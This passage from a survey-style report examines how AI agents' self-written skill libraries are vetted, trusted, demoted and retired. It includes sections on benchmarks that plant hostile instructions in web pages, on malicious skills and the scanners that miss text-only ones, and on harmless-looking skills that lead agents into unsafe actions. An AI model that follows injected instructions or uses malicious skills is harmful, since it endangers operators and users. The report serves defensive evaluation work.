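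On the same benchmark, agents with these skills finished 26.4% of tasks without breaking a policy, compared with 11.5% without skills and 8.2% with skills from one of the other methods. On a second benchmark, which plants hostile instructions in web pages, the attacks succeeded in 1.2% of cases. When Chen and colleagues removed the learned limits, this rose to 10.8%, and the share of tasks completed fell from 79.8% to 76.2%. The percentages fit about 84 tasks, so the limits prevented roughly eight successful attacks.

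However, nothing outside the model enforces these guards, so the planner can misjudge or ignore them. Most of the models tested on the second benchmark rarely followed the instructions, but one small model followed them 31.8% of the time with the limits in place. The planner also receives at most three risk guards per skill by default, so if a refund skill had separate guards for the date, payment method, amount and earlier refunds, one would be left out. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the guards can miss risks the agent did not encounter while learning.

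## Promotion, demotion and retirement after a skill is in use

Few operators can run enough tests before admission to be sure of a skill, so they have to get much of the evidence from its use. They need rules for how much success moves a skill to a higher tier, how much failure moves it to a lower one, and when to remove it from the library.

### Zep's maturity tiers

Zep gives each admitted version of a skill one of three maturity tiers. A version is *provisional* if one case supports it and *corroborated* if two or more do. It becomes *established* once its trust value reaches a set threshold.

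The trust value depends on trials. A trial is a full or partial use of the skill that an independent party has confirmed as a success or a failure. Abandoned tasks don't count, and neither do successes that only the agent reports. The trust value is the lower end of the 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for a success rate estimated from limited data. With a success rate p over t trials, and z = 1.96,

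trust = (p + z²/2t − z√(p(1 − p)/t + z²/4t²)) / (1 + z²/t).

If every trial succeeded, this reduces to t/(t + 3.84), so ten successes in ten trials give 10/13.84, or about 0.72.

Zep uses a second number, the search weight, to rank skills when the agent looks for one:

w = (k × n/(n + 1) + s) / (k + t).

Here n is the number of supporting cases, s the number of successful trials and t the number of all trials. The constant k is the number of trials the starting estimate counts as. Chalef and colleagues give no value for k or for the trust threshold. The table uses assumed values of 4 for k and 1 for n.

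| Successes / trials | Trust value | Search weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 / 0 | None yet | 0.50 |
| 1 / 1 | 0.21 | 0.60 |
| 10 / 10 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| 16 / 16 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 16 / 17 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| 24 / 25 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

A skill needs sixteen straight successes to reach a trust value of 0.80. If the seventeenth trial fails, it needs eight more successes to get back above that threshold. A skill that succeeds 85% of the time would typically need about 250 trials to reach it. The test is also weaker if the service recalculates the trust value after every trial, because even a skill whose true success rate is exactly 80% will eventually cross the threshold.

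The search weight changes faster. Zep multiplies it by how well the skill's description matches the request. A skill with three supporting cases starts with a weight of 0.75, so a skill with one case needs a text match 1.5 times as strong to rank equally. Four straight successes would close that gap, but a lower-ranked skill gets fewer chances to succeed.

These tiers don't limit what a skill may do. Unless the shop requires approval for payments, a provisional refund skill can pay customers as freely as an established one. No one has tested whether the tiers help. In the main benchmarks, Chalef and colleagues froze the skills and listed them in the prompt, so neither the trust value nor the search weight had any effect.

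### A good record without a useful skill

A high success rate doesn't show that a skill helps, because the agent might have succeeded without it. In Zep's own AppWorld runs, the best configurations passed 92.7% of attempts with no skills. An agent that good has a 30% chance of sixteen straight successes with a skill that does nothing, and the useless skill would almost certainly become established within a couple of hundred trials. But a skill for disputed customs charges that raised the agent's success rate from 30% to 60% would never get near the threshold.

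The tasks on which agents use a skill also differ from the rest. In EnterpriseOps-Gym, attempts in which the agent read the skill written for that very task passed 63% to 83% of the time, depending on the model and effort, while attempts that used only other skills passed 28% to 47% of the time. Much of that gap probably reflects the tasks, since most skills came from tasks the stronger model had solved, which tend to be easier. Chalef and colleagues say that only a controlled evaluation can estimate a skill's effect. Their trust value is better treated as a measure of how reliably the agent does the job when it uses the skill. That helps in deciding whether an employee can stop checking refunds, but it doesn't justify keeping the skill.

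### The Digital Apprentice's graduation rules

Weber and Taneja's framework, the Digital Apprentice, keeps a separate tier for each skill and bases promotion on how often a person has to correct the agent's work.

| Tier | What the agent does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-L0, observe-only | Watches people work and produces nothing | Guides the observation |
| L0, sandbox | Writes isolated drafts | Reviews every draft |
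| L1, draft | Prepares outputs meant for execution | Approves each one before it takes effect |
| L2, autonomous | Carries out the work under monitoring | Steps in for exceptions |

The move from observing to the sandbox needs only a person's authorization. For later promotions, the system divides the skill's outputs into separate windows of equal length and calculates the share that a person corrected in each. A skill moves up if all of these conditions hold:

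- The correction rate is lower than it was three windows earlier.
- The rate is at or below a fixed limit.
- If the operator has a validated quality scorer, a required share of the outputs in the window reach its pass mark.
- A person has authorized the promotion.

Suppose the shop uses windows of 20 refunds and a limit of 5%. If employees correct four refunds in the first window, three in the second and one in each of the next two, the refund skill qualifies after 80 refunds. But a skill that never needed a correction could not meet the first condition, because its rate can't fall below zero. With small windows, a skill can also meet the limit by luck. A skill that is wrong 15% of the time has an 18% chance of needing no more than one correction in 20 outputs.

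The system automatically demotes a skill if the correction rate exceeds a second limit, or if the agent's inputs differ too much from those it has seen before. Jiang and colleagues would demote a skill after one safety violation, whereas Weber and Taneja use a rate so that ordinary errors don't cause repeated demotions and promotions. To regain its tier, a demoted skill must meet all the conditions again and get a new authorization. However, the correction rate is a less reliable warning on the autonomous tier, because people no longer look at every output and can only correct the errors they notice.

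Weber and Taneja did not test any of these rules. Their pilot used 40 to 60 prompts per condition, and one language model graded another's answers on six qualities. When requests moved to a new topic, the average score fell only from 0.957 to 0.930, but the score for giving a clear next step fell to 0.770. Switching to a method that combined several draft answers brought the average back to 0.957. This suggests that a monitor should track each quality separately, since an average can hide a decline in one.

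### Withholding skills at random

The most direct way to measure a skill's usefulness is to withhold it some of the time. *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Duan and colleagues, 2026) does this while training a model. Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights to make successful behaviour more likely, so a skill that helped early in training may be unnecessary or harmful later. The paper's method, TrackRL, has the model attempt each training task eight times. For each attempt, it decides at random, separately for each selected skill, whether to include that skill. In two of the eight attempts, it also leaves out all skills of one type, either whole-task or single-step.

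This compares attempts with and without the skill on the same task, using the same model. If three of four attempts succeed with the skill and two of four succeed without it, the difference in success rate is 0.25. Tossing a separate coin for each skill keeps a useless skill from being credited with the effect of a good one in the same prompt. TrackRL averages these differences into a utility score, giving more weight to recent comparisons and to those with attempts split evenly between the two conditions. It also calculates a standard error, which measures how uncertain the score is.

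A new skill is safe from removal until it has appeared in ten comparisons. After that, one of three things can end its time in the library:

- **Harm.** TrackRL removes the skill if its utility plus two standard errors is below zero, so that even an optimistic estimate is negative. Neither that skill nor a close copy may return.
- **Absorption.** TrackRL retires a skill for whole tasks if it no longer adds anything and the model does well without it. The model's success rate without the skill, minus two standard errors, must be at least 50% and no lower than its usual rate on that type of task without such skills.
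- **Lack of space.** If a pool holds more than 300 skills, TrackRL drops those with zero or negative utility, starting with the worst. It spares skills that are still under protection, even if the pool stays too large.

One skill was removed from the library when its utility reached −0.11. Another was removed after the model's estimated success rate without it rose from 50% to 97%. A third remained in the library, with a utility of 0.07 after 310 comparisons.

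Zhu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on ALFWorld's household tasks. With its library, the TrackRL model succeeded in 78.1% of games in familiar rooms and 71.9% in new ones, compared with 58.6% and 53.0% for ordinary training without skills. Without access to the library, the TrackRL model still succeeded in 72.7% and 64.1%. On AppWorld's standard test tasks, the TrackRL model completed 23.2% with the library, compared with 15.5% for training without skills.

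Two further versions help show what the tracking and removal rules contributed. When TrackRL included or withheld all retrieved skills together, success in familiar rooms with the library fell to 61.7%. When it measured each skill but never removed any, success was 71.9%, a loss of eight games out of 128, which could be chance. Keeping every skill had a much larger effect when the model played without the library, where success fell from 72.7% to 53.1%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a library that never shrinks leaves the model dependent on outside guidance. They report no confidence intervals, and a second training run might give different results.

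The careful tests for harm and absorption accounted for few of the removals. In the run from the untrained model, TrackRL retired 14 skills and deleted 497, mostly for lack of space. When it deletes skills to free space, it uses only their estimated utility, with no margin for error, so it probably also deleted some useful skills that had unlucky early results. When training started from a stronger model, there was always enough space, and TrackRL retired 33 skills and deleted nine.

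A shop can't repeat the same customer's refund eight times to test its refund skill, but it could withhold the skill from a random half of its tickets. Suppose the skill lowers the share of correct refunds from 90% to 80%. TrackRL's rule for harm would need about 200 tickets to have a 50% chance of removing the skill, which would have caused about ten wrong refunds by then. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their rule is slow to remove harmful skills and say that real deployments need additional checks that don't wait for statistical evidence.

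Systems also differ in whether a removed skill may come back. *Selm* (2026) moves skills of little use to a "graveyard" and bars them from returning under the same identity, although a renamed copy might get past the ban. *EvoMoSkill* (2026) keeps retired skills as inactive drafts that the system can revise and test again. Keeping a draft seems better for a skill that can be fixed, such as a refund skill with one missing condition, while a permanent ban suits a malicious skill.

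### Skills the model no longer needs

If a skill makes no difference to an agent's results, the model may have learned to do the task without it, or the agent may be failing both with and without it. *Beyond Gain* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) points out that a rule based only on the difference in results would retire the skill in both cases. If the agent fails either way, the operator should repair the skill or keep it for a model that can use it.

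One proposal is to retire a skill for a particular model if that model scores at least 0.8 on a matching task without it. A high score could also mean that the task was too easy to need the skill, so the score counts only if the skill helps at least one other model on the same task. Nearly half of the high scores failed this check.

Wang and colleagues compared the two approaches on public skills, using tasks that a language model generated from each skill. When they made the decision on one task and checked it on another, the rule based on a near-zero difference between scores with and without the skill retired 45% of the skills whose tasks the model could not do either way. The rule based on the unaided score retired 14%. The second rule's decisions often differed between models, so a library that serves several models should retire a skill only for the models that no longer need it. TrackRL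 avoids retiring skills for tasks the model still cannot do by requiring both a lack of benefit and good results without the skill.

### Faults that build up across a library

Some faults are visible only across the whole library. *SkillOps* calls them "skill technical debt", after the software term for shortcuts that make later work harder. Two skills may do the same job, or one may produce an output that the next can't read. Each skill may still work on its own, but either fault can disrupt later tasks that combine several skills.

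The system scores each skill on five measures of health: how often it is used successfully, whether it has duplicates, whether its outputs fit the skills that depend on them, how often it fails, and whether anything checks its result. It then merges duplicates, repairs failing skills, and adds missing checks or converters. It retires a little-used skill only if a duplicate exists, which protects skills needed only for rare events, such as a product recall. Most of this work follows fixed rules, so maintaining 2,000 skills took nine model calls.

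The full system correctly planned 79.5% of 185 household tasks from ALFWorld, compared with 70.6% for the best alternative. That alternative also reached 79.5% when it received the same structured task details as the full system. Turning off library maintenance lowered the full system's score by 7.6 points. The drop was the same for a library of 200 curated skills and for one of 1,000 that included hundreds of deliberately damaged copies, so the benefit may have little to do with removing accumulated faults. Cleaning the library for seven other agents raised their scores by 0 to 2.9 points. All these figures come from comparing written plans with a model solution, and no agent carried the plans out.

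Li cites stronger evidence from AutoRefine, a system tested on travel planning. Without regular pruning and merging, its pass rate fell from 35.6% to 31.1%, its library grew to 4.5 times the size, and its measure of how much of the library the agents used fell from 0.71 to 0.08.

Deleting skills solely because they go unused can make a library much smaller. In *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026), agents improved machine learning code over many rounds, and one version deleted lessons that the model kept passing over. With one model, that version ended with 31 skills, compared with 312 in an unmanaged library. This works for a single research project, but the shop might delete its product-recall skill a month before needing it. The paper also warns that merging similar skills can blur when each one applies, the same kind of mistake that Zep made with two AppWorld procedures. Removing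 a bad skill also doesn't remove its influence on later skills, as Shang and colleagues found when their cleanup recovered only part of the lost performance.

### When a skill should lose earned trust

A skill's record covers one version of its text, used by one model with certain tools on certain kinds of task. If any of these changes, the old results may no longer apply, and the tier based on them needs to be reviewed.

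**An edited skill.** Suppose the refund skill has fifty straight successes, which gives it a trust value of 0.93. The agent then rewrites it and drops the date check. If the new version inherits the old record and fails its first five trials, its trust value is still 0.804, so it stays established at a threshold of 0.80 until a sixth failure. Its trust value would be zero if it had started with no record.

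Zep keeps every version unchanged and links each trial to the version the agent used, so an operator can tell the records apart. Resetting trust completely after every edit would send a proven skill back to full supervision over a corrected spelling mistake, which might discourage people from making small improvements. A program could compare the two versions and send only larger changes to a reviewer, but the right cut-off is uncertain. In a test reported in *Agent Skill Security* (Badhe, Chung and Tiwari, 2026), such a comparison caught every harmful update but also flagged 37% of harmless ones at its strictest setting and 5% at a looser one. The shop could keep using the old version while an employee has to approve the new one's work, and switch once the new version has done at least as well on the same tickets. If the shop later restores the old text, the old record applies again, provided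 nothing else has changed.

A skill can also fail because something it depends on has changed, even if its own text stays the same. *Internal APIs Are All You Need* (2026) describes a marketplace for skills that call websites' internal interfaces. Every six hours, a program tests those interfaces with harmless requests. The marketplace ranks skills lower in search if they show signs of trouble, and hides those with confirmed failures from search until they pass again.

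Reacting to every outside change would cause many false alarms. SkillGuard, the system in *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026), therefore checks only the assumptions a skill relies on. For example, it checks a software version number in an installation command but ignores the same number in a comment. The system, which is unrelated to Pan and colleagues' permission system of the same name, raised no false alarms in 599 cases where nothing important had changed. A simpler monitor that didn't make this distinction had a false alarm rate of 40%. With the best model, SkillGuard found 76% of known changes that did matter. Telling a model which assumption had failed raised the success rate of a single repair attempt from 10% to 78%. For many repairs, however, the check only confirmed that the new value had replaced the old one. The live version relies on public sources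 such as software registries, so the shop would have to connect its own returns policy before the system could detect that the claim period had fallen to 14 days.

Retesting an established skill on a fixed set of tasks can reveal changes that nobody thought to monitor. *EvoMoSkill* retires a skill if its success rate on such tasks stays too far below its rate at admission. A shop, for example, would have to update the expected answers whenever its policy changed, or a skill that still applied an old 30-day limit would keep passing.

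Skills often still help after an agent switches to a new model, but usually less than skills revised for that model. *SkillRevise* (2026) tested four models with skills that GPT-5.5 had produced, on 57 tasks where GPT-5.5 had succeeded using them.

| Model | No skill | GPT-5.5's skill | Skill revised for this model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 28.1% | 57.9% | 71.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24.6% | 47.4% | 66.7% |
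| Kimi 2.6 | 28.1% | 33.3% | 57.9% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 10.5% | 19.3% | 45.6% |

The loss was smaller in *CoEvoSkills*, where GPT-5.2 passed 65.0% of tasks with skills from Claude Opus 4.6 and 69.8% with its own. *WikiSkill* suggests that general procedures transfer well, while workarounds for one model's weaknesses can make another perform worse. An operator who changes models should therefore keep the library but repeat the tests, starting with skills that can move money.

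A skill may face a new kind of task after it has earned its tier. The refund skill, for example, might earn its tier on card payments before the shop starts selling gift cards. Its record would then include no gift-card refunds, and a single trust value would mix a few early gift-card failures with hundreds of easy card successes. *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* reports that even a change of professional role lowered a PDF skill's scores. The shop could record results separately for each payment method and let the skill act alone only on methods where it has a record. Weber and Taneja's rule for unfamiliar inputs has a similar aim, but it demotes the whole skill, so a run of gift-card requests would also put ordinary card refunds back under supervision.

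## Measuring whether the gate catches bad skills

A gate's records show how many skills it rejected, but not how many of those rejections were right. To find out, an operator can plant skills of known quality among the real candidates. The shop might plant a refund skill that employees have relied on for months, the same skill without its date check, a page of generic customer service advice, and a skill that allows claims for 60 days instead of 30. The false admission rate is the share of planted bad skills that the gate admits, and the false rejection rate is the share of planted good skills that it rejects.

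Measuring either rate takes many planted skills. If a gate stops 45 of 50 harmful ones, its true catch rate could be from about 79% to 96%. The result also covers only the faults that somebody thought to plant. A gate that catches every skill with a missing date check may still let through one that contains a customer's address.

### What a 90% catch rate means

Suppose the gate checks 1,000 candidate skills, of which 50 are harmful and 950 are useful and safe. It catches 90% of the harmful skills and wrongly rejects 10% of the others.

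| | Admitted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Useful and safe | 855 | 95 | 950 |
| Total | 860 | 140 | 1,000 |

The gate reduces the share of harmful skills from 5% of the candidates to 0.6% of the library. But only 45 of its 140 rejections (32%) are correct, because good candidates outnumber harmful ones 19 to 1. At ten minutes each, an employee could review all the rejected skills in about 23 hours and could add 95 good ones to the library.

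When harmful skills are rarer, a much smaller share of the gate's rejections are correct. In the registry survey described earlier, 0.16% of skills were confirmed malicious. At that rate, 100,000 candidates would include 160 malicious skills. The same gate would reject 144 of them along with 9,984 good skills, so about 1.4% of its rejections would be correct.

The quality of the admitted skills also depends on what share of the candidates are useless. In Chettupalli and Dingari's simulated library, where 94% of the candidates had no effect, 52% of the skills that a single t-test admitted were useless.

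Error rates don't measure how much damage the five admitted harmful skills do. The agent may never open them, or it may have them in context while it writes twenty others. The operator also has to run the agent on new tasks with the gated library and compare the results with those from using no skills, all the candidates, and a random selection of candidates as large as the gated library. The random selection is needed because the gate might help only by keeping the library small. The ablations on Terminal-Bench 2 included no planted skills of known quality, so they gave no error rates.

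### Live trials with planted skills

Chettupalli and Dingari planted skills in live trials of their gate, which applies the betting test to newly generated task variants. They used Claude Haiku 5.5 and NVIDIA's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

In the first family of tasks, the model reads a server log and names the client with the most errors. The logs follow two house conventions that a reader can't guess. For example, the first field is the machine that wrote the line, not the client. In the second family, the model adds up revenue from a list of orders and has to know that one code marks internal test orders. Each family had a skill with the right conventions, a placebo of similar length with generic advice, and a skill with wrong instructions. The log family also had a skill with leaked answers, made by adding the solutions to 300 public examples to the placebo.

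The table gives each decision, the number of variants it took, and the passes with and without the skill.

| Tasks | Planted skill | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs | Right conventions | Admitted after 28 (28 / 0) | Admitted after 29 (29 / 1) |
| | Placebo | Refused after 209 (12 / 11) | Refused after 232 (12 / 10) |
| | Leaked answers | Refused after 191 (12 / 12) | Refused after 168 (7 / 8) |
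| | Wrong conventions | Refused after 150 (9 / 11) | Refused after 111 (0 / 5) |
| Orders | Right convention | Admitted after 52 (52 / 26) | Admitted after 50 (50 / 24) |
| | Placebo | Refused after 209 (98 / 97) | Refused after 168 (91 / 92) |
| | Wrong rule | Refused after 26 (1 / 10) | Refused after 18 (0 / 10) |

All 14 decisions were right. The leaked answers did not help because the exam used variants created after the skill was written. The wrong log conventions did Haiku little harm because it solved only about 6% of the logs without help, so its score had little room to fall. A trial meant to expose harmful skills needs tasks that the agent can often do unaided.

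Refusing a skill also doesn't show that it does harm. Haiku passed one of 26 variants with the wrong rule for orders, compared with ten without it, but the gate's confidence bound still allowed for a lift of up to 16.6 points. Chettupalli and Dingari conclude that a registry needs a separate test to label skills as harmful.

These good skills were easy to recognise because the tasks were built to need them. Three published skills by other people, for academic references, news style and commit messages, were a more realistic test. The gate admitted all three on both models, after 11 to 72 variants. The reference skill had the smallest lifts, 14 points with Haiku and 20 with Nemotron. Chettupalli and Dingari picked skills whose rules a program can check and wrote the tasks themselves, so these results don't show how often published skills help.

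The gate also admitted the placebo for the news skill, which contained general advice on writing, verification and corrections but none of the rules that the checker graded. Haiku passed 9 of 44 variants with it and 1 without, and Nemotron passed 8 of 68 with it and none without. The admission was correct, because the text did raise the pass rate. With the placebo, Haiku used the required "over" instead of "more than" in 12 of the 31 news briefs that called for it, and never did so without it. Chettupalli and Dingari think the advice led both models to apply newsroom conventions they had already learned. They recommend taking a placebo from an unrelated activity. For a refund skill, a page on gardening would therefore be a better placebo than the shop's page on customer service.

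In the last trial, they used third-party tasks from Google DeepMind's maths question generator. They chose two kinds of question, on prime numbers and on dividing large numbers, that Haiku answers correctly 30% to 60% of the time. The candidates were three published maths skills, a placebo, and a skill with wrong shortcuts. The gate refused all five on both models. With Haiku, every candidate lowered the pass rate, by 5 to 31 points.

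The skill with wrong shortcuts raised Nemotron's pass rate by 5.7 points over 600 variants. Its instructions were to trust short rules instead of long calculations, and with it the share of answers on which Nemotron ran out of tokens fell from 35% to 1%. The exam reached its 600-variant limit before the evidence was strong enough to admit the skill. Chettupalli and Dingari estimate that a skill with that lift would be admitted within that limit only 18% of the time, so the exam may have wrongly rejected a skill that was written to do harm but helped Nemotron.

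Across these trials, the gate admitted the two planted helpful skills and the three published ones on both models, ten out of ten. That result is still compatible with a false rejection rate of up to 26%. Most of the lifts were also large, and in the simulations described earlier, the same kind of gate often rejected skills with a lift of 10 points.

Each of these studies cost less than $10 in model calls. An earlier run on SkillsBench cost about $75 and admitted no skills, mainly because software failures and access restrictions left only 29 of the 87 tasks scorable. Some tasks need environments that the agent software won't start, so the failures weren't random.

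### Scanners and known malicious skills

Planting also works for safety checks if someone has established which skills are malicious. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 presumed harmless ones. Two researchers examined and confirmed 703 malicious skills from public registries, and another 27 came from the test suites of existing scanners. A language model wrote the other 3,214 by adding harmful behaviour to ordinary public skills.

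A coding agent tested each generated candidate skill in a sandbox. A candidate stayed in the benchmark only if the system logs showed the intended behaviour or a second model confirmed it, which happened for 86% of 3,757 candidates. A skill whose harm was purely in its text could also stay if the agent had recognised and refused its instructions. Two reviewers then checked 300 of the generated skills and agreed with every label. The harmless skills are popular downloads from ClawHub that had passed the registry's screening.

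Guo, Jia and colleagues ran twelve scanner configurations on the whole set. The last column of this table is calculated from the two before it, for a registry in which 0.16% of skills are malicious.

| Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged | Share of alerts that would be correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, full mode | 98.4% | 23.4% | 0.7% |
| Cisco, with a language model | 92.7% | 36.6% | 0.4% |
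| Tencent AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 15.5% | 0.9% |
| Snyk | 28.7% | 2.1% | 2.2% |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 0.1% | 26% |

The first three use a language model to read a skill's instructions and code together. They catch most malicious skills, but they also flag ordinary ones that install software or ask for a password. Snyk's scanner and VirusTotal, a Google service that combines many antivirus engines, rarely flag harmless skills but miss most of the malicious ones. VirusTotal's near-perfect record on harmless skills probably overstates its accuracy, because ClawHub's own screening uses it.

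Harm is harder to find when it is only in a skill's instructions. Tencent's scanner caught 99.2% of the skills with harmful code but 74.8% of those with harmful text alone. Sentry's scanner still caught 97.6% of the text-only group in the results from Guo, Jia and colleagues, although they write in their summary that the best scanner "collapses" on that group.

They also tried eleven tools designed for other jobs, such as checking software packages or filtering prompts. The five that caught at least 96% of the malicious skills also flagged at least 87% of the harmless ones. Pairing the tools didn't solve this. Accepting an alert from either tool added false alarms, and when both had to agree, the pairs mostly missed the malicious skills or still flagged most of the harmless ones.

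A scanner's ranking depends heavily on the sample. VirusTotal's catch rate rises from 21.6% to 87.9% when only the 703 skills from registries are counted, which would make it one of the best scanners. Two accounts had published 81% of those skills, and most of them did harm in the same way. VirusTotal caught 99.3% of skills of that kind, but no more than 17% of each of three other kinds.

*SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite pattern with another scanner, SkillWard, which caught 60.7% of the malicious skills in MalSkillBench but only 7.1% of 157 malicious skills that an earlier study had confirmed in registries. The paper also presents its own scanner, designed for small models that an operator can run locally. Fixed programs list what the skill's files can do, the model infers from SKILL.md what the skill should need, and a second call to the model judges whether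 the behaviour is justified. In MalSkillBench, this scanner caught 86.9% of the malicious skills and flagged 5.1% of the harmless ones. It caught 73.7% of the 157 confirmed skills.

Comparing behaviour with purpose seems essential for a small model. When Ou and colleagues removed the step that infers the purpose, the catch rate on a third benchmark dropped from 96.1% to 29.2%. When they ran Cisco's and Tencent's scanners with a small model, Cisco's flagged 46.0% of the harmless skills in MalSkillBench and Tencent's flagged 23.0%, both higher than the rates in the table. An operator who changes the model behind a scanner should therefore measure the scanner's error rates again.

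### How many flagged skills are suspicious

In real registries, nobody knows for certain which skills are bad, and the scanners disagree. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) collected 238,180 skills from three marketplaces and GitHub. The marketplaces' own scanners flagged 46.8% of skills on ClawHub, 23% on Skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory. Of the 27,111 Skills.sh skills that five scanners had all examined, 8,402 were flagged by at least one scanner, but only 33 by all five.

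Many skills on GitHub belong to larger projects that may explain behaviour a scanner flags. For instance, a deployment skill would be expected to run commands on a server if its project is a deployment tool. Holzbauer and colleagues sampled skills that both Cisco's scanner and a GPT-5.3 analysis had flagged, and used a model to compare each skill with its project's documentation and code. Of 2,887 skill-project pairs, 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious. The comparison cost about one cent per pair.

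Some of the other 99.5% may still be malicious. The final count includes a skill only if it fits its project and the project itself looks suspicious, so a malicious skill inside a respectable project would count as cleared. The model received at most three code files per project and 100 lines of each. An attacker can also write documentation that matches the skill. The study left out ClawHub, the source of the 703 registry skills in MalSkillBench, because its skills have no GitHub project to compare with. Two reviewers judged 18 projects by hand and found all of them harmless, but with so few, up to 15% of the flagged projects could still be malicious. The study is still strong support for treating an alert as a reason to look closer instead of rejecting the skill automatically.

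The number of skills flagged for review depends on the auditor. *SkillProbe* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) audited the 2,500 most downloaded skills on ClawHub with a system that looks for malicious patterns, compares documentation with code, and simulates dangerous combinations of skills. The system approved 9.9% without any findings and 59.8% with minor ones, and marked 30.4% as needing review. The paper describes this as over 90% of popular skills failing a rigorous audit, although the system approved about 70% of the skills. When eight models audited the same 20 skills, the share marked for review ranged from 5% to 45%. None of these figures is an error rate, because nobody had established which skills were unsafe.

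### Why a gate needs separate tests for lift and safety

A skill can raise the pass rate and still be unsafe. Chettupalli and Dingari ran NVIDIA's SkillSpector scanner on the 232 skills that come with the SkillsBench tasks. It flagged eight as skills not to install. These belonged to eight different tasks, and the skills had raised the pass rate on six of them. Across all 87 tasks, the risk score had no significant relationship with how much the skills raised the pass rate. In three separate readings, language models agreed that only one of the eight was a real concern, a security-testing skill that told the agent to obtain access its task didn't require. A test based only on pass rate could have admitted that skill, while an automatic ban on flagged skills would have needlessly removed the other seven.

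Skills can lead to harm that nobody intended. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) tested harmless-looking skills that agents had derived from their own runs. The skills helped with the tasks but also led to additional unsafe actions. A check on each tool call limited those actions, and the skills still helped, though less than without the check. According to the study, counting only whether a harmful task succeeds can miss unsafe actions an agent takes before failing.

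The two tests also have opposite defaults when there is too little evidence. A lift test rejects the skill because nothing shows that it helps, while a scanner normally admits it because no problem was found. Merging the two into one score would let a large lift make up for a safety problem. *SkillTester* (2026) and *SkillAudit* (2026) keep them separate. *SkillTester* measures usefulness by comparing paired runs, gives no credit if the agent never used the skill, and grades security separately. *SkillAudit* checks both whether the skill contains a risk and whether an agent can be led to act on it, because some agents recognise the danger and refuse. However, *SkillAudit* measures usefulness on only three generated tasks per skill, far fewer than a reliable admission needs.

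Using two tests also rejects more good skills than using one. If a lift test wrongly rejects 10% of useful, safe skills and Sentry's scanner flags 23.4% of them, only 69% pass both, assuming the errors are independent. That is another reason to send a flagged skill to an employee instead of deleting it.

### Weak labels and harm that comes late

A gate's measured error rate is reliable only if the test skills are labeled correctly. Guo, Jia and colleagues treat 4,000 popular ClawHub skills as harmless, while SkillProbe flagged 30.4% of the top 2,500 on the same registry for review. The two samples probably overlap a great deal, so either some of the labels are wrong or SkillProbe is far too cautious. Planted skills can also be mislabeled. In the trials by Chettupalli and Dingari, a supposed placebo helped both models, and a supposedly harmful skill seems to have helped one. A tester who planted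 those two skills and trusted their labels would have wrongly counted accepting the placebo as an error, and would have counted rejecting the other skill as correct when it may not have been.

Benchmarks are also biased towards harm that appears quickly. MalSkillBench limits each sandbox run to six minutes, so its generated skills include only those whose harm the verifier could confirm in that time. Ou and colleagues exclude behaviour that emerges only while a skill runs. Neither study would detect a refund skill that becomes wrong when the shop changes its policy, or one whose faults spread to skills the agent writes later.

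Rare harm is just as easy to miss. Suppose a refund skill pays the wrong person once in 1,000 refunds. An exam with 135 variants, the median in the stricter estimate for SkillsBench skills, has a 13% chance of including at least one such payment. A 95% chance would require about 3,000 variants.

### Following a skill from draft to high trust

No published test follows self-written skills from the first draft to a high trust tier and counts the harm at each stage. *SkillFlow* rates six benchmarks on seven features, such as whether agents write their own skills, revise them and reuse them over time. Only SkillFlow itself has all seven, but none of the features concerns safety or permissions. *SkillWiki* (2026) describes a system that took one skill, based on API documentation, through production, verification, release, repair and archiving. This shows that the software supports every stage,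 but the evaluation did not measure how the skills affected agents on wider benchmarks or long tasks.

A fuller test would start with traces that contain known faults or leave out a known rule. The agent would write skills from these traces, and the gate would admit or reject them. The admitted skills would then gain or lose trust through simulated work, including edits and policy changes. At each tier, the tester would measure how many faulty skills remained, how long it took to demote them, and how much money they had cost by then.

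Multiplying the results of separate studies can't replace such a test, because the gate, the period of supervised use and the final review can all miss the same fault for the same reason. If each caught 90% of faulty skills independently, only one faulty skill in 1,000 would reach the highest tier. But the refund skill without a date check passes the replay because the test tickets are recent, works well under supervision because few customers ask for refunds on old orders, and reaches its final review with a clean record.
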